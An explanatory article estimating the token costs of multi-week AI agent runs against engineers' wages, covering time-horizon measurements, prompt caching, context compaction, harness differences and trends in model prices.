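# The inference cost of multi-week AI agent runs compared with human labor

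## What is being compared, and why it matters for longer agent runs

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools in a loop. It reads the state of its task, takes an action such as editing a file or running a test, reads the result and acts again, until it finishes or something stops it. An agent run is one attempt at a task. Inference cost is the cost of running a trained model, as opposed to training it. Answering a single chatbot question usually costs cents, but a run that lasts for days can involve thousands of calls to the model and cost enough to compare with the wages of a person doing the same work.

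The cost of AI agents relative to human labor has become part of an argument about where AI development is heading. Some writers hold that agents will cost more than people on very long tasks, and that developers will then have less reason to build agents for them. Others answer that agents have still cost a small fraction of what people cost, even as tasks have grown longer. Most of the dispute depends on quantities that an outsider can roughly estimate.

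### The argument in steps

1. Longer tasks use more tokens, the units of text (about three quarters of an English word each) in which providers measure and bill the use of a model. The sections on token counts and token prices test this.
2. Agents fail more often on longer tasks, so the buyer pays for more attempts per correct result. The section on retries tests this, using a "half-life" model in which the chance of failure per hour of task stays constant.
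3. Longer runs need more human watching and checking. The section on supervision tests this.
4. Beyond some task length, these costs together exceed the wages of a person doing the task. Three sections test this: one against runs that lasted days or weeks, one against the trend in agents' cost relative to humans, and one by looking for the budget at which a human becomes the better buy.
5. Buyers will not pay more for an agent than for a person. The section on developers' incentives tests this.
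6. Developers who cannot sell long runs have less reason to train and deploy models for them. The section on incentives tests this too.

Even if steps 1 to 3 are true, step 4 could be false, because the human price also rises with the length of the task. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that an engineer costs about eight times as much for an eight-hour task as for a one-hour task. For agents to lose any initial price advantage, their cost therefore has to grow faster than task length for long enough to erase it. If tasks triple in length each year and the agent's cost of doing them also triples, the ratio of agent cost to human cost stays the same.

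Ord also draws a milder conclusion than step 6, that practical use would lag behind what agents can do in principle while buyers waited for prices to fall. The incentive to keep training could still be strong during such a delay.

Step 5 also has a gap, because wages cap what a buyer will pay only when a suitable person is available and can finish in time. A buyer who needs the result by Friday, or who cannot hire the specialist at any price, might reasonably pay more.

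### What the provider bills

Each call to the model within a run is a step. The model keeps no memory between steps, so the harness (the software that gives the model tools and manages its history) must resend the context each time: the instructions, the files read so far, and the earlier actions and their results. Providers commonly divide the tokens in a step into three classes and charge a different rate for each.

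Input tokens are text that the model has not processed before, such as a new error log. Cached tokens are earlier context that the provider has stored in processed form and lets the model re-read at a steep discount. Output tokens are everything the model writes, including intermediate reasoning that the user may never see, and they usually cost several times as much as input. The price of one step is then:

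*step cost = (new input tokens × input price) + (cached tokens × cached price) + (output tokens × output price)*

Suppose an agent with a history of 100,000 tokens reads a 2,000-token test log and writes a 500-token reply. The provider bills 2,000 tokens at the input price, 500 at the output price and 100,000 at the cached price, and the next step starts with a history of 102,500 tokens. Because the old text is forty times as long as the new text, the discount on cached tokens and any trimming of the history can affect the cost of a long run more than the amount the agent writes.

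The formula for inference cost does not include hours. An agent that waits all night for a test to finish uses no tokens during that time, though the machine running the test may cost money to rent. An agent that writes quickly can incur the same inference cost in an afternoon as a slower one does in a week.

### Task length and time horizons

"A two-week task" can mean one that would take a skilled human two weeks or one that keeps an agent running for two weeks, and much confusion about long runs comes from mixing the two. Task length here means the human time. The agent's running time is usually shorter. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page maintained by the nonprofit evaluation group METR. This is mainly because agents take fewer actions, since they often write working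 code in one go and have less to look up. Two weeks of human work might take an agent a day or two. An agent that has been running for two weeks may be doing months' worth of human work, or it may be stuck.

METR's measure of capability, the time horizon, uses task length in the human sense. METR gives an agent a large set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, each with a human completion time attached, and fits a curve to its successes and failures. In its usual form the curve is

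*p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)*

where *t* is the human time for the task, *p* is the agent's chance of success, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks lengthen. *H* is the 50% time horizon: when *t* equals *H*, the chance is one half. The average conceals a good deal. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours METR found that it succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A buyer whose task falls in the hopeless third gains nothing by paying for another attempt.

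The curve also assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for the AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, relaxed that assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and rose almost linearly elsewhere. This supports step 2 for the range that matters here, at least up to the longest tasks METR had to test.

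Even after METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January 2026 and doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more, only 31 of the 228 tasks were that long. The best models soon had time horizons too long for so few tasks to measure reliably. Claude Opus 4.5, which METR added in December 2025, had a horizon of about five hours. Its successor, Opus 4.6, came out two and a half months later with a horizon of about 12 hours and a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In May 2026, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

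METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November 2026 and presents new evaluations of public models. Using figures from The Information, the news article *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The new suite has much longer tasks than the old one, but most of their human times are estimates. It is probably fair to read the one-week figure as about 40 hours, give or take a factor of two or more.

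The 40-hour figure also may not carry over to ordinary work, because METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a result that a program can mostly check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, a stricter standard than METR's headline 50%, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. Faisal gives the internal horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Some of the difference may come from tasks that nobody could have completed, an objection that Naam discusses. Even so, failed attempts and extra checking make messy work more expensive for an agent to do, whatever happens to the price of tokens.

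In METR's usage, a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a buyer could give them to a thousand workers at once. A prototypical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. The worry about the cost of long runs applies to work like this, whose parts depend on one another. When the problems are separate, a failure spoils one small piece, and the agent's price relative to a human's is the same as on short tasks.

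### The price of the human

The human side of the comparison is the loaded wage, which is what an employer pays for an hour of work, including benefits and overhead. Two figures recur for software and machine-learning specialists. Ord reads a rate of about $120 an hour off a METR chart that plots human and agent performance against money spent. METR's study of agents speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, uses $150. Over a working year of 2,080 hours, these rates come to about $250,000 and $312,000, so they suit experienced people in an expensive labor market. For an employer who pays $50 an hour, the same token bill would be three times as large relative to wages as it would be at $150.

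The number of hours is much less certain than the rate. For most tasks in its original suite, METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average, gave them roughly the same instructions as the agents, and took the geometric mean of the times from their successful attempts. This method introduces two biases, one that raises the estimated hours and one that lowers them.

These professionals were new to each project, so METR thinks its times are probably too long. It compares the professionals to new hires or freelance contractors. A company choosing between an agent and the engineer who wrote the code should use that engineer's hours, which may be far fewer. If the engineer needs half the time, the cost of human labor halves and the agent's relative cost doubles.

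The other bias is against the agent. It comes from counting the agent's failures but leaving out people who attempted hard tasks and failed, even though employers pay for those hours too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) re-ran METR's analysis with the failed human attempts taken into account, and the models' horizons rose by 28 to 47%.

For tasks of several weeks, human completion times are almost all estimated rather than measured, partly because measuring them is expensive. At $150 an hour, timing three people on a single 80-hour task would cost $36,000. METR (2026) explains in a note on its statistical model that its task suite has always mixed timed and estimated lengths, and the estimates are concentrated among the long tasks. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between one person and another would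 move time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The pace of doubling changed by less than 10% under every version of the analysis, so the trend is more certain than the absolute length of the horizons, which a price comparison needs.

### The cost identity and a running example

The agent's side of the comparison has four parts:

*agent cost = (token cost per attempt × expected attempts) + supervision + other compute*

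Token cost per attempt is the sum of the step costs over one run. Expected attempts is the average number of runs needed to get one correct result. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success *R*, that number is 1/*R*, and the product in brackets becomes the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. Erol and colleagues (2025) call this quantity the cost-of-pass, and METR lists it in a review of ways to measure agents against humans. Supervision is the time people spend setting up the task, watching the run and checking the result, priced at their own loaded wage. Other compute covers machines the agent uses for anything besides running the model, such as training experiments or large test suites. METR recommends counting other compute for both humans and agents, so the price of experiments that a person would also need belongs on both sides.

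The cost ratio is the agent's cost divided by the human's cost for the same task. Below 1, the agent is cheaper. (METR's review defines a similar measure the other way up, human over agent, so that a high number favors the agent.)

A coherent piece of software work that would occupy one engineer for two working weeks takes 80 hours, which costs $12,000 at $150 an hour or $9,600 at $120. Faisal reports a horizon of one working week for the best current models. This task is twice that long, so on METR's curve they would fail at it more often than they succeed. If the 80-hour estimate is off by up to the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler used, the engineer could need from 35 to 184 hours, at a cost of about $5,200 to $27,600 at $150 an hour. An agent with a cost ratio of 0.05 would still be cheaper than the engineer anywhere in that range, but one with a ratio of 0.7 might not be.

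For the agent to cost no more than the human, its whole bill must fit within $12,000. Eight hours of an engineer's supervision would cost $1,200, leaving $10,800. If there is no other compute to pay for and one independent attempt in three succeeds, the agent would match the human price at $3,600 of tokens per attempt.

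## Working out how many tokens a long run uses

Most of what an agent reads during a long run is text it has read before, because the harness resends the history at every step and each step adds to it. Estimating the cost requires knowing how much old text the agent rereads at each step and what the provider charges for it.

Suppose an agent needs 6,400 steps for the 80-hour software task from the previous section, or 80 steps per hour of human work. Its context starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and a few files. Each step adds 1,500 tokens, of which 1,000 are new input, such as test results, and 500 are the model's output. The provider charges $5 per million tokens of new input, $0.50 per million cached tokens and $30 per million tokens of output. All of these numbers are assumptions. The next section covers the prices, and the rest can be checked against records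 of real sessions.

### Why reading grows with the square of run length

At the first step the model reads the starting context. At the second it reads the starting context plus 1,500 tokens, and by step 1,001 it reads the starting context plus 1.5 million. If the context starts at *c* tokens and each of *n* steps adds *a* tokens, the total over the run is

*tokens read = c × n + a × n(n − 1)/2*

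In a long run, the history term, roughly *a × n²/2*, is much larger than the starting-context term, so doubling the number of steps about quadruples the number of tokens read. In the example, the starting context contributes 128 million tokens and the accumulated history contributes 30.7 billion.

Real runs fit the formula well. *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction* (Xiao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) collected runs in which an agent fixed real software issues. The average run took 40 steps and ended with a history of 48,400 tokens. The formula gives half of 48,400 times 40, or 968,000 tokens, and the measured total was 1.0 million. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the growth of input as exponential, but re-reading by itself makes input grow with the square of the number of steps, which is far slower than exponential growth over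 a long run.

Even if token use grows only with the square of task length, the agent costs far more than the engineer. At $5 per million, reading 30.8 billion tokens costs about $154,000, nearly 13 times the engineer's $12,000. Wages rise only in proportion to task length, so as tasks get longer, such an agent would eventually cost more than a person. But current models couldn't complete this run, because the context would reach 9.6 million tokens and the longest contexts they accept are about one million, according to Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*. The example run would hit that limit after about 650 steps, a tenth of the way through.

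### Prompt caching lowers the price of re-reading

The discount on cached text is typically 90%, and more on some late-2026 models. It applies only when a call begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one, which lets the provider reuse its stored work. With the discount, the cost of reading in the example falls from $154,000 to about $15,400. The discount doesn't change the number of tokens, so a run twice as long still costs four times as much to read.

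Ali, Novik and colleagues (2026), in *The Harness Effect*, give a formula for the average price of an input token under caching:

*effective price = input price × (1 − h × (1 − κ))*

Here *h* is the share of input tokens that come from the cache, and κ is the cached price as a fraction of the full price. *TokTier* (2026) reports an *h* of 94.1% across about 5.1 billion tokens of everyday coding-agent traffic. With κ at 0.1, the input for that traffic cost about 15% of the full price.

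Caching loses no information, but a run can easily miss the discount. The discount covers only text that matches the stored prompt without a break from the first token, so a changing timestamp near the top makes everything after it full price. Stored text also expires, commonly after five minutes or an hour. If an agent waits overnight for a test, its first step in the morning is billed at full price, which is 55 cents for 110,000 tokens. A run would lose most of the saving only if the cache expired at most of its steps, perhaps because each one starts a long training job. Some providers also charge more than the input price to store text. The premium was 25% in the bills that Weinberger and Hozez (2026) reconstructed in *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*.

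Measured savings from caching are large but vary considerably. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) reports reductions of 41 to 80% in the cost of long agent tasks at three providers, and *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) reports 69 to 75% for Claude Sonnet 5 compared with the same runs priced without a cache. Running a model in a mismatched harness can eliminate these savings. In *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills* (2026), Claude models cost about 6 to 10 times as much per run in OpenAI's Codex harness, which recorded no cached reads for them, as in Anthropic's Claude Code, where cached reads made up over 90% of tokens. A GPT model cost nearly the same in both harnesses. The paper's dollar figures are the harnesses' own estimates, so these multiples are approximate.

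### Compaction caps the context

Compaction replaces a long history with a shorter one. The harness can delete old tool results, drop the oldest steps, ask a model to write a summary, or combine these. Ali and colleagues describe a typical design in which, when the history reaches 80% of the available space, the harness replaces older steps with a record of decisions, constraints, rejected approaches, files touched and next steps. It copies the user's requirements word for word and leaves the latest 4 to 12 messages unchanged.

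Suppose the harness in the example compacts the context to 20,000 tokens whenever it reaches 200,000. The context then takes 120 steps to refill, so the harness compacts it 53 times in 6,400 steps. The average context is 110,000 tokens however long the run lasts, so total reading is about 110,000 × *n* tokens and now grows in proportion to run length.

| Cost of re-reading over 6,400 steps | Tokens read | Without caching | With caching |
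|---|---|---|---|
| No compaction | 30.8 billion | $154,000 | $15,400 |
| Compaction to 20,000 tokens at 200,000 | 0.7 billion | $3,500 | $350 |

The remaining costs are small. The agent writes 3.2 million tokens, which cost $96, and takes in 6.4 million new ones, which cost $32. Each compaction costs about 50 cents if the summary is 10,000 tokens long: 10 cents to read the old context, 30 cents to write the summary and 10 cents to process the new context at full price. The 53 compactions cost about $27 in total. One attempt therefore costs about $500 in tokens, or eight cents a step, and a run twice as long would cost about $1,000. With caching and compaction, longer tasks use more tokens in total, but no more per hour of human work.

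According to Park and colleagues, compaction saves money when the tokens removed, times the cached price per token, times the number of steps remaining, exceed the cost of compacting plus the cost of any steps the agent spends recovering what it lost. In the example, removing 180,000 tokens saves nine cents at each later step, so a 50-cent compaction pays for itself in six steps. By this rule, the harness should compact more often. Lowering the threshold to 75,000 tokens would cut the total bill to about $360 but require about 175 compactions instead of 53.

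The arithmetic leaves out the information lost in compaction, which can affect whether a run succeeds. *Beyond Token Savings* (Satish, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly 35,000 runs of three small open-weight models on software and command-line tasks under different compaction policies. One experiment used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 25 software tasks and varied the threshold for a policy that summarizes the whole history. Raising the threshold from 10,000 to 20,000 tokens cut compactions from 4.85 to 1.15 per attempt and raised the success rate from 51% to 63%. Input cost fell from 10% above that of an agent that kept its full history to 8% below.

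The method of compaction mattered as much as its timing. On 100 software tasks, the same model solved 53% with its full history. Clearing old tool results left success unchanged and cut the input bill by 29%. Summarizing everything cut the bill by only 7% and lowered success to 42%, so input cost per solved task rose by about 17%. Compaction did worse on command-line tasks, where most policies lowered success by 5 to 13 percentage points. Satish and colleagues suspect that an agent fixing software can use the code to recover much of what it forgets, whereas command-line work depends more on remembering earlier results. If so, compaction should suit a two-week software project fairly well, provided the agent keeps its plans and test results in files.

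Compaction can also improve results when the context would otherwise run out of room. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) tested an agent on 169 software tasks with a context window of only 20,480 tokens. A harness that shortened old tool results and also reacted when the agent stalled raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72.

How well an agent works after dozens of compactions in one run is much less certain. With one policy, the Qwen model in Satish and colleagues' experiments compacted about nine times per solved command-line task and fewer than twice per solved software task. The example run would compact 53 times. If the twentieth summary omits a constraint, every later summary will omit it too, unless the agent finds it again in a file.

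### How the assumptions compare with recorded sessions

The average context of 110,000 tokens is realistic. In *TraceLab* (2026), a collection of 4,265 real sessions with coding agents, the agents re-read an average of about 117,000 tokens per step in Codex and 194,000 in Claude Code. *The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (2026) includes sessions from a heavy Claude Code user whose 54,170 calls read 4.45 billion tokens, or about 82,000 per call. At *TraceLab*'s Claude Code average, re-reading in the example would cost about $620 instead of $350.

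New text per step is harder to estimate, because a few steps add very large amounts. The median step in *TraceLab* added under 900 tokens of input, close to the example's 1,000, but the mean was about 5,300 for Codex and 8,500 for Claude Code. Some of the largest additions are probably old text that had expired from the cache while the user was away. If the run averaged as much new input and output per step as Claude Code did, the agent would compact its context about every 20 steps and the bill would rise from $500 to about $920.

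In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested agents on 45 software tasks that annotators expected to take a person more than an hour, nearly all between one and four hours. The model DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 104 steps per task in one harness and 141 in another. That works out to between 26 and 141 steps per hour of human work, a range that includes the example's 80. Stronger models may need far fewer. Park and colleagues found that the more capable models finished short benchmark tasks in 10 to 15 steps on average.

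The example's cost breakdown also looks right. Re-reading accounts for 70% of the cost. Park and colleagues found that this share rose with context length, from 13–30% in the shortest sessions to 53–73% in the longest. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026) reports a share of 59.5% for the *TraceLab* sessions as a whole.

Late-2026 results suggest that $500 is probably enough for a strong model on orderly work. On Liu and Han's 45 tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 cost about 40 cents per attempt and solved 36 to 38. That is between 10 and 40 cents per hour of human work, at prices a little below the example's, compared with the $6.30 per hour allowed in the example. Part of the gap is reasonable because a short task ends before the context fills up, while an agent on a long task carries a large context at nearly every step. The 45 tasks were also tidy software issues,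 which are a poor guide to two weeks of connected work.

Newer and stronger models seem to use fewer tokens for the same task, though their advantage shrinks on harder tasks. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), frontier models used 42% as many tokens as weaker models on the easiest tasks, but 61 to 86% as many on the harder half. The frontier models still cost two to three times as much per attempt because their tokens were more expensive.

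### Why the same task can cost twice as much the next time

Bai and colleagues measured how much token use varies. They had eight models attempt each of 500 real software issues four times, for 16,000 runs in all, using the open-source harness OpenHands. The models were Claude Sonnet (3.7, 4 and 4.5), GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Coder. On average, an agent used over a thousand times as many tokens per task as a chat about code.

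A breakdown for Sonnet 4.5 divided each run into setting up, exploring, fixing, validating and closing. Re-reading cached text was the largest cost in every phase, even though it has by far the lowest price per token. That cost rose smoothly as a run went on. Sudden jumps in cost came from single steps in which the agent opened a new file, ran tests or wrote a long script.

When one model attempted the same issue four times, the most expensive attempt cost on average about twice as much as the cheapest. In extreme cases, token use differed by up to a factor of 30. Accuracy was highest among attempts of middling cost, and in the expensive ones agents repeatedly reopened and re-edited the same files. Models also used more tokens on issues that none of them could solve than on issues that all of them solved, with a difference of under 0.5 million tokens for GPT-5 and about 2 million for Kimi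 K2. Bai and colleagues think the models have no reliable way to detect that a task is hopeless and stop.

Human time was only weakly related to token use, with a rank correlation of 0.32, and 11% of the issues rated at more than an hour used fewer tokens than the average issue rated at under 15 minutes. Two projects that would each take an engineer 80 hours could therefore have quite different token bills. The models' predictions of their own token use were not much help either. They correlated with actual use at 0.39 at best, and every model's predictions were too low. A buyer might do better to set a spending cap and check progress as the run approaches it. Some of the variation should average out over thousands of steps, but averaging won't offset the tokens used by an agent that spends three days on a wrong approach.

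### Trimming the history as the agent works

Compaction happens only when the context is nearly full, but a harness can also remove useless text throughout the run. Xiao and colleagues read 100 recorded runs and found three kinds of waste in almost all of them: irrelevant text, such as lists of cache files; repeated text, such as code that appears both in an edit and in its result; and text that was no longer needed, such as files the agent had opened and ruled out.

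Their tool, AgentDiet, uses a second, cheaper model to trim the agent's history, because the agents they tested tended to ignore instructions to trim their own. The second model reads a step from shortly before the current one, along with a little of the surrounding history, and shortens the step if it is long enough to justify the expense. In one case it cut a 1,995-token test log, which mostly listed passed tests, to 259 tokens that kept the single failure. Across two models and two benchmarks, AgentDiet removed 39.9 to 59.7% of input tokens and lowered total cost by 21.1 to 35.9%, with no loss of performance. Cost fell by a smaller percentage than tokens because most of the deleted text would have been billed at the lower cached rate, the second model adds its own cost, and each edit invalidates the cache from that point on.

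Two other experiments found that trimming raised costs. Weinberger and Hozez compared paid runs of Claude Code with and without compression of tool results. The most aggressive compressor removed 38.4% of the tokens in those results, but the cost rose by 6.8%. Agents sometimes searched again for what the compressor had cut, and they had to re-read the whole context at every extra step. In *Context Has a Price* (2026), a replay of recorded runs suggested that one trimming rule would save about 4.5%, but the cost rose by 4.0% when live agents used it. With only one run on each of 115 tasks, a rise that small could be chance.

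Run length probably explains much of the disagreement. Weinberger and Hozez's runs averaged 4.5 steps, which left few later steps in which deleting text could save more than it cost. Park and colleagues combined several methods of trimming history and saving steps, which cut cost by 7% in runs that used fewer than 100,000 tokens in total and by 33% in runs above a million. Average accuracy fell by about 3%, and between 17% and 29% of tasks became more expensive. The example run reads 700 million tokens, so the potential savings are large, but it already uses compaction, which removes some of the same waste. A further saving of a third would therefore be optimistic.

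### How much depends on the harness

Ali and colleagues at the software company Writer ran 22 business tasks on six models, using both the company's new harness and its previous one. With the new harness, average cost per task fell by 41%, from $0.21 to $0.12, and cost fell by at least a third on every model. Tokens per task fell by 38%, from 14,200 to 8,800. The share of work completed was about the same, at 0.81 against 0.78.

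These results are weak evidence about long runs, because Writer was testing its own product against a weak baseline and the median task took less than a minute. The token counts are also puzzling. The old harness sent a 49-kilobyte prompt (about 12,000 tokens) at every step, so a task that used 14,200 tokens could have included only one step. Either most tasks took one step or the count leaves out some of the repeated text.

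Liu and Han's comparison is more informative, because they had no product to sell and repeated their runs to see how much results vary by chance. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and a minimal harness called mini-SWE-agent. Switching harness changed the outcome of about as many tasks as rerunning the same harness did. The effect on cost depended on the model: the most expensive harness cost 8% more than the cheapest for Claude Opus 5.5, but three to four times as much for GLM-5.3-Flash. mini-SWE-agent sends 800 tokens of standing instructions with each step, compared with 16,600 for Claude Code. Yet with DeepSeek-V4-Flash it used the most tokens of the three, because the agent took more steps and its history kept growing.

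Gaps are larger when a harness handles a model badly. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) reports a 40-fold difference in tokens per solved task between harnesses, partly due to steps in which the agent did nothing. In *kw-bench* (2026), Claude Code ran another company's model, read documents as page images and kept every image in the context. The agent made 358 calls and averaged 458,000 tokens per call, about four times the example's average. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) reports that token use nearly doubled over 35 releases of one harness, with no overall improvement in results.

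*How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) reports that some harnesses caused waste by starting software tasks in the wrong Python environment, so agents ran into errors and retried repeatedly. Over a two-week run, a buyer would have time to notice and fix a problem like this. Another pattern of waste appeared at nearly the same rate in all five harnesses tested, which suggests that it comes from the model.

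### What running many agents in parallel adds

A harness can split a long task among several agents, each with its own context. If *k* agents each take *n/k* steps and none of them compacts its context, the history term falls from *a × n²/2* to *a × n²/(2k)*, because no agent has to re-read the others' work. Compaction removes most of this advantage, since it already makes the number of tokens read grow linearly with the number of steps, though a narrower context can still help. Park and colleagues estimated that keeping unrelated subtasks in separate contexts would save 2% of the cost of their smallest runs and 30% of the cost of their largest.

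However, each agent has to learn the project for itself. Park and colleagues found that 42% of directory listings repeated one that another session had already made. If seven extra agents each load 50,000 tokens of shared files, the initial cost is under $2. Coordination costs more, because agents write instructions and reports to one another and wait for each other's results, and then someone has to merge the pieces and test whether they work together. At eight cents a step, 1,000 steps of coordination would add $80 to the example. Incompatible changes to the same code could add a good deal more.

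Using several agents instead of one has both raised and lowered token use in measured runs. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a system that divides work among a manager, an executor and an auditor. It used 2.3 times as many tokens as a single agent on one benchmark and 24% fewer on another, where it also succeeded more often. On one set of tasks, it raised Qwen 3.7-Plus's use from 10.7 million to 34.3 million tokens per task but reduced Claude Opus 4.7's. Ali and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that single agents use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent.

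At that ratio, using a team would raise the example's bill from $500 to about $1,900, still below the $3,600 per attempt at which the agent in the previous section's illustration cost as much as the engineer. A harness that tripled the team's token use would raise the bill to about $5,700.

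## Choosing the price per token

The running example uses the launch prices per token of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model in the summer of 2026. By that autumn, OpenAI was selling a small model, GPT-6 Luna, at about a fiftieth of those prices, and a new flagship that cost more than Sol for both input and output. The choice of model can therefore change the bill far more than most of the adjustments in the previous section.

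The price of a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to repair a routine bug, falls quickly as newer and smaller models reach it, but the price of the best model may not fall at all. People who disagree about whether AI is getting cheaper or more expensive are often describing these different trends. A two-week software task is at or beyond the limit of what current models can do, so anyone who wants an agent to attempt one today has to pay for the best models. The falling price of a fixed capability indicates what the same run might cost in a year or two.

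### How quickly a fixed level of capability gets cheaper

In 2025, the research organization Epoch AI tracked the price per token of matching once-leading models' scores on six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and by December 2024 the small model Phi 4 beat its score at $0.12 per million.

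Prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. Some of the steepest rates come from short periods. The price of matching GPT-4o's score on the science questions fell from $7.50 to $0.12 in seven months. The price of matching GPT-3's score on a broad multiple-choice exam fell more slowly, from $60 to $0.07 in almost three years, or about tenfold a year. Epoch AI noted that the fastest declines were all recent and might not last.

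These are prices per token, and newer models often write far more tokens per answer because they reason at length first. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, priced whole benchmark runs instead. They multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest price that any provider charged at the time, using archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. The prices came from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and tracks what they cost. They then fitted the equation

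*log(benchmark cost) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t*

where *t* is time and the logit stretches the scale of scores near 0% and 100%, where gains are harder to see. The coefficient β₂ gives the rate at which cost changes for a fixed score. The main results cover only models that offered a better score or a lower price than anything before them, since a buyer would have little reason to choose the others.

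| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost at a fixed score | 90% confidence interval | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software issues) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 | 13 |

The software result is the most relevant to agents but the least certain, and its interval includes the possibility that costs rose. Gundlach and colleagues had no past prices for cached tokens, so they applied current ones throughout, which is a serious gap for long runs. The rate of decline also varied within a single benchmark. On the science questions, the cost of scores in the highest band fell 31-fold a year, compared with only 1.7-fold for the lowest band.

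The prices of OpenAI's cheapest models fell at least as fast in 2026. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest of three models, launched at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, according to an announcement that the programmer Willison (2026) quoted in June. OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% on 30 July, as it announced in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), and Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported the new rates as $0.20 and $1.20. With the usual 90% discount on cached text, the cut lowers the cost of one attempt at the running example from about $101 to $20. GPT-6 Luna followed on 22 September at $0.10 and $0.50, according to Franzen's *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (2026). At those rates, an attempt costs about $10.

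Developers rarely cut the price of a model already on the market. Gundlach and colleagues found only one such cut in their data for proprietary models, so buyers have mostly had to switch models to get lower prices. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode*, OpenAI also said that Luna matched the leading models of a year earlier and cost about 6 cents for a task that had cost a dollar with them. That is a 17-fold fall in a year, which is faster than the measured rates for science and mathematics but within both Epoch AI's range and the wide interval for software.

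Part of the decline comes from models that need fewer tokens. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a blog post summarizing an Epoch AI analysis, gives an example from university-level mathematics. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on a set of problems. That December, GPT-5.2 got the same score with 5 million.

### Why the best model can get more expensive

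Over the same period, the cost of running the top-scoring model on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, according to Gundlach and colleagues. Both trends can hold at once. If inference gets ten times cheaper but the next improvement in score takes a hundred times as much of it, the cost of the record score rises tenfold. The evidence for the rising cost is weaker, because only five to seven models per benchmark set a record.

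The rise matters less for software than for science questions. On the science questions, about half of the measured progress went along with higher spending. On software issues and mathematics, the best models improved only 12 to 14% faster than models did at a constant cost, so a buyer of coding agents with a fixed budget would still have received most of the improvement. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct results, may have raised these scores without directly making the models more expensive to run.

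The flagships' list prices have gone up and down. In September 2026, OpenAI raised its top input price from $5 for GPT-5.6 Sol to $10 for GPT-6 Astra, and its output price from $30 to $50. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 for input and $40 for output. Anthropic kept its best generally available model at $10 and $50 in September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). It then also went down to $8 and $40. If each model used the same number of tokens, an attempt at the running example would have cost about $500 at OpenAI's flagship prices in the summer, $975 in September and $495 in November.

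### What the example costs at current list prices

The table below gives standard prices per million tokens in late 2026, from OpenAI's price lists and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page. The last two columns use the previous section's token counts, with prompt caching and compaction.

| Model | New input | Cached input | Output | One attempt | Per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $1.00 | $50 | $975 | 15¢ |
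| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $0.40 | $40 | $495 | 7.7¢ |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.20 | $40 | $350 | 5.5¢ |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $0.10 | $10 | $125 | 1.9¢ |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $10 | 0.2¢ |

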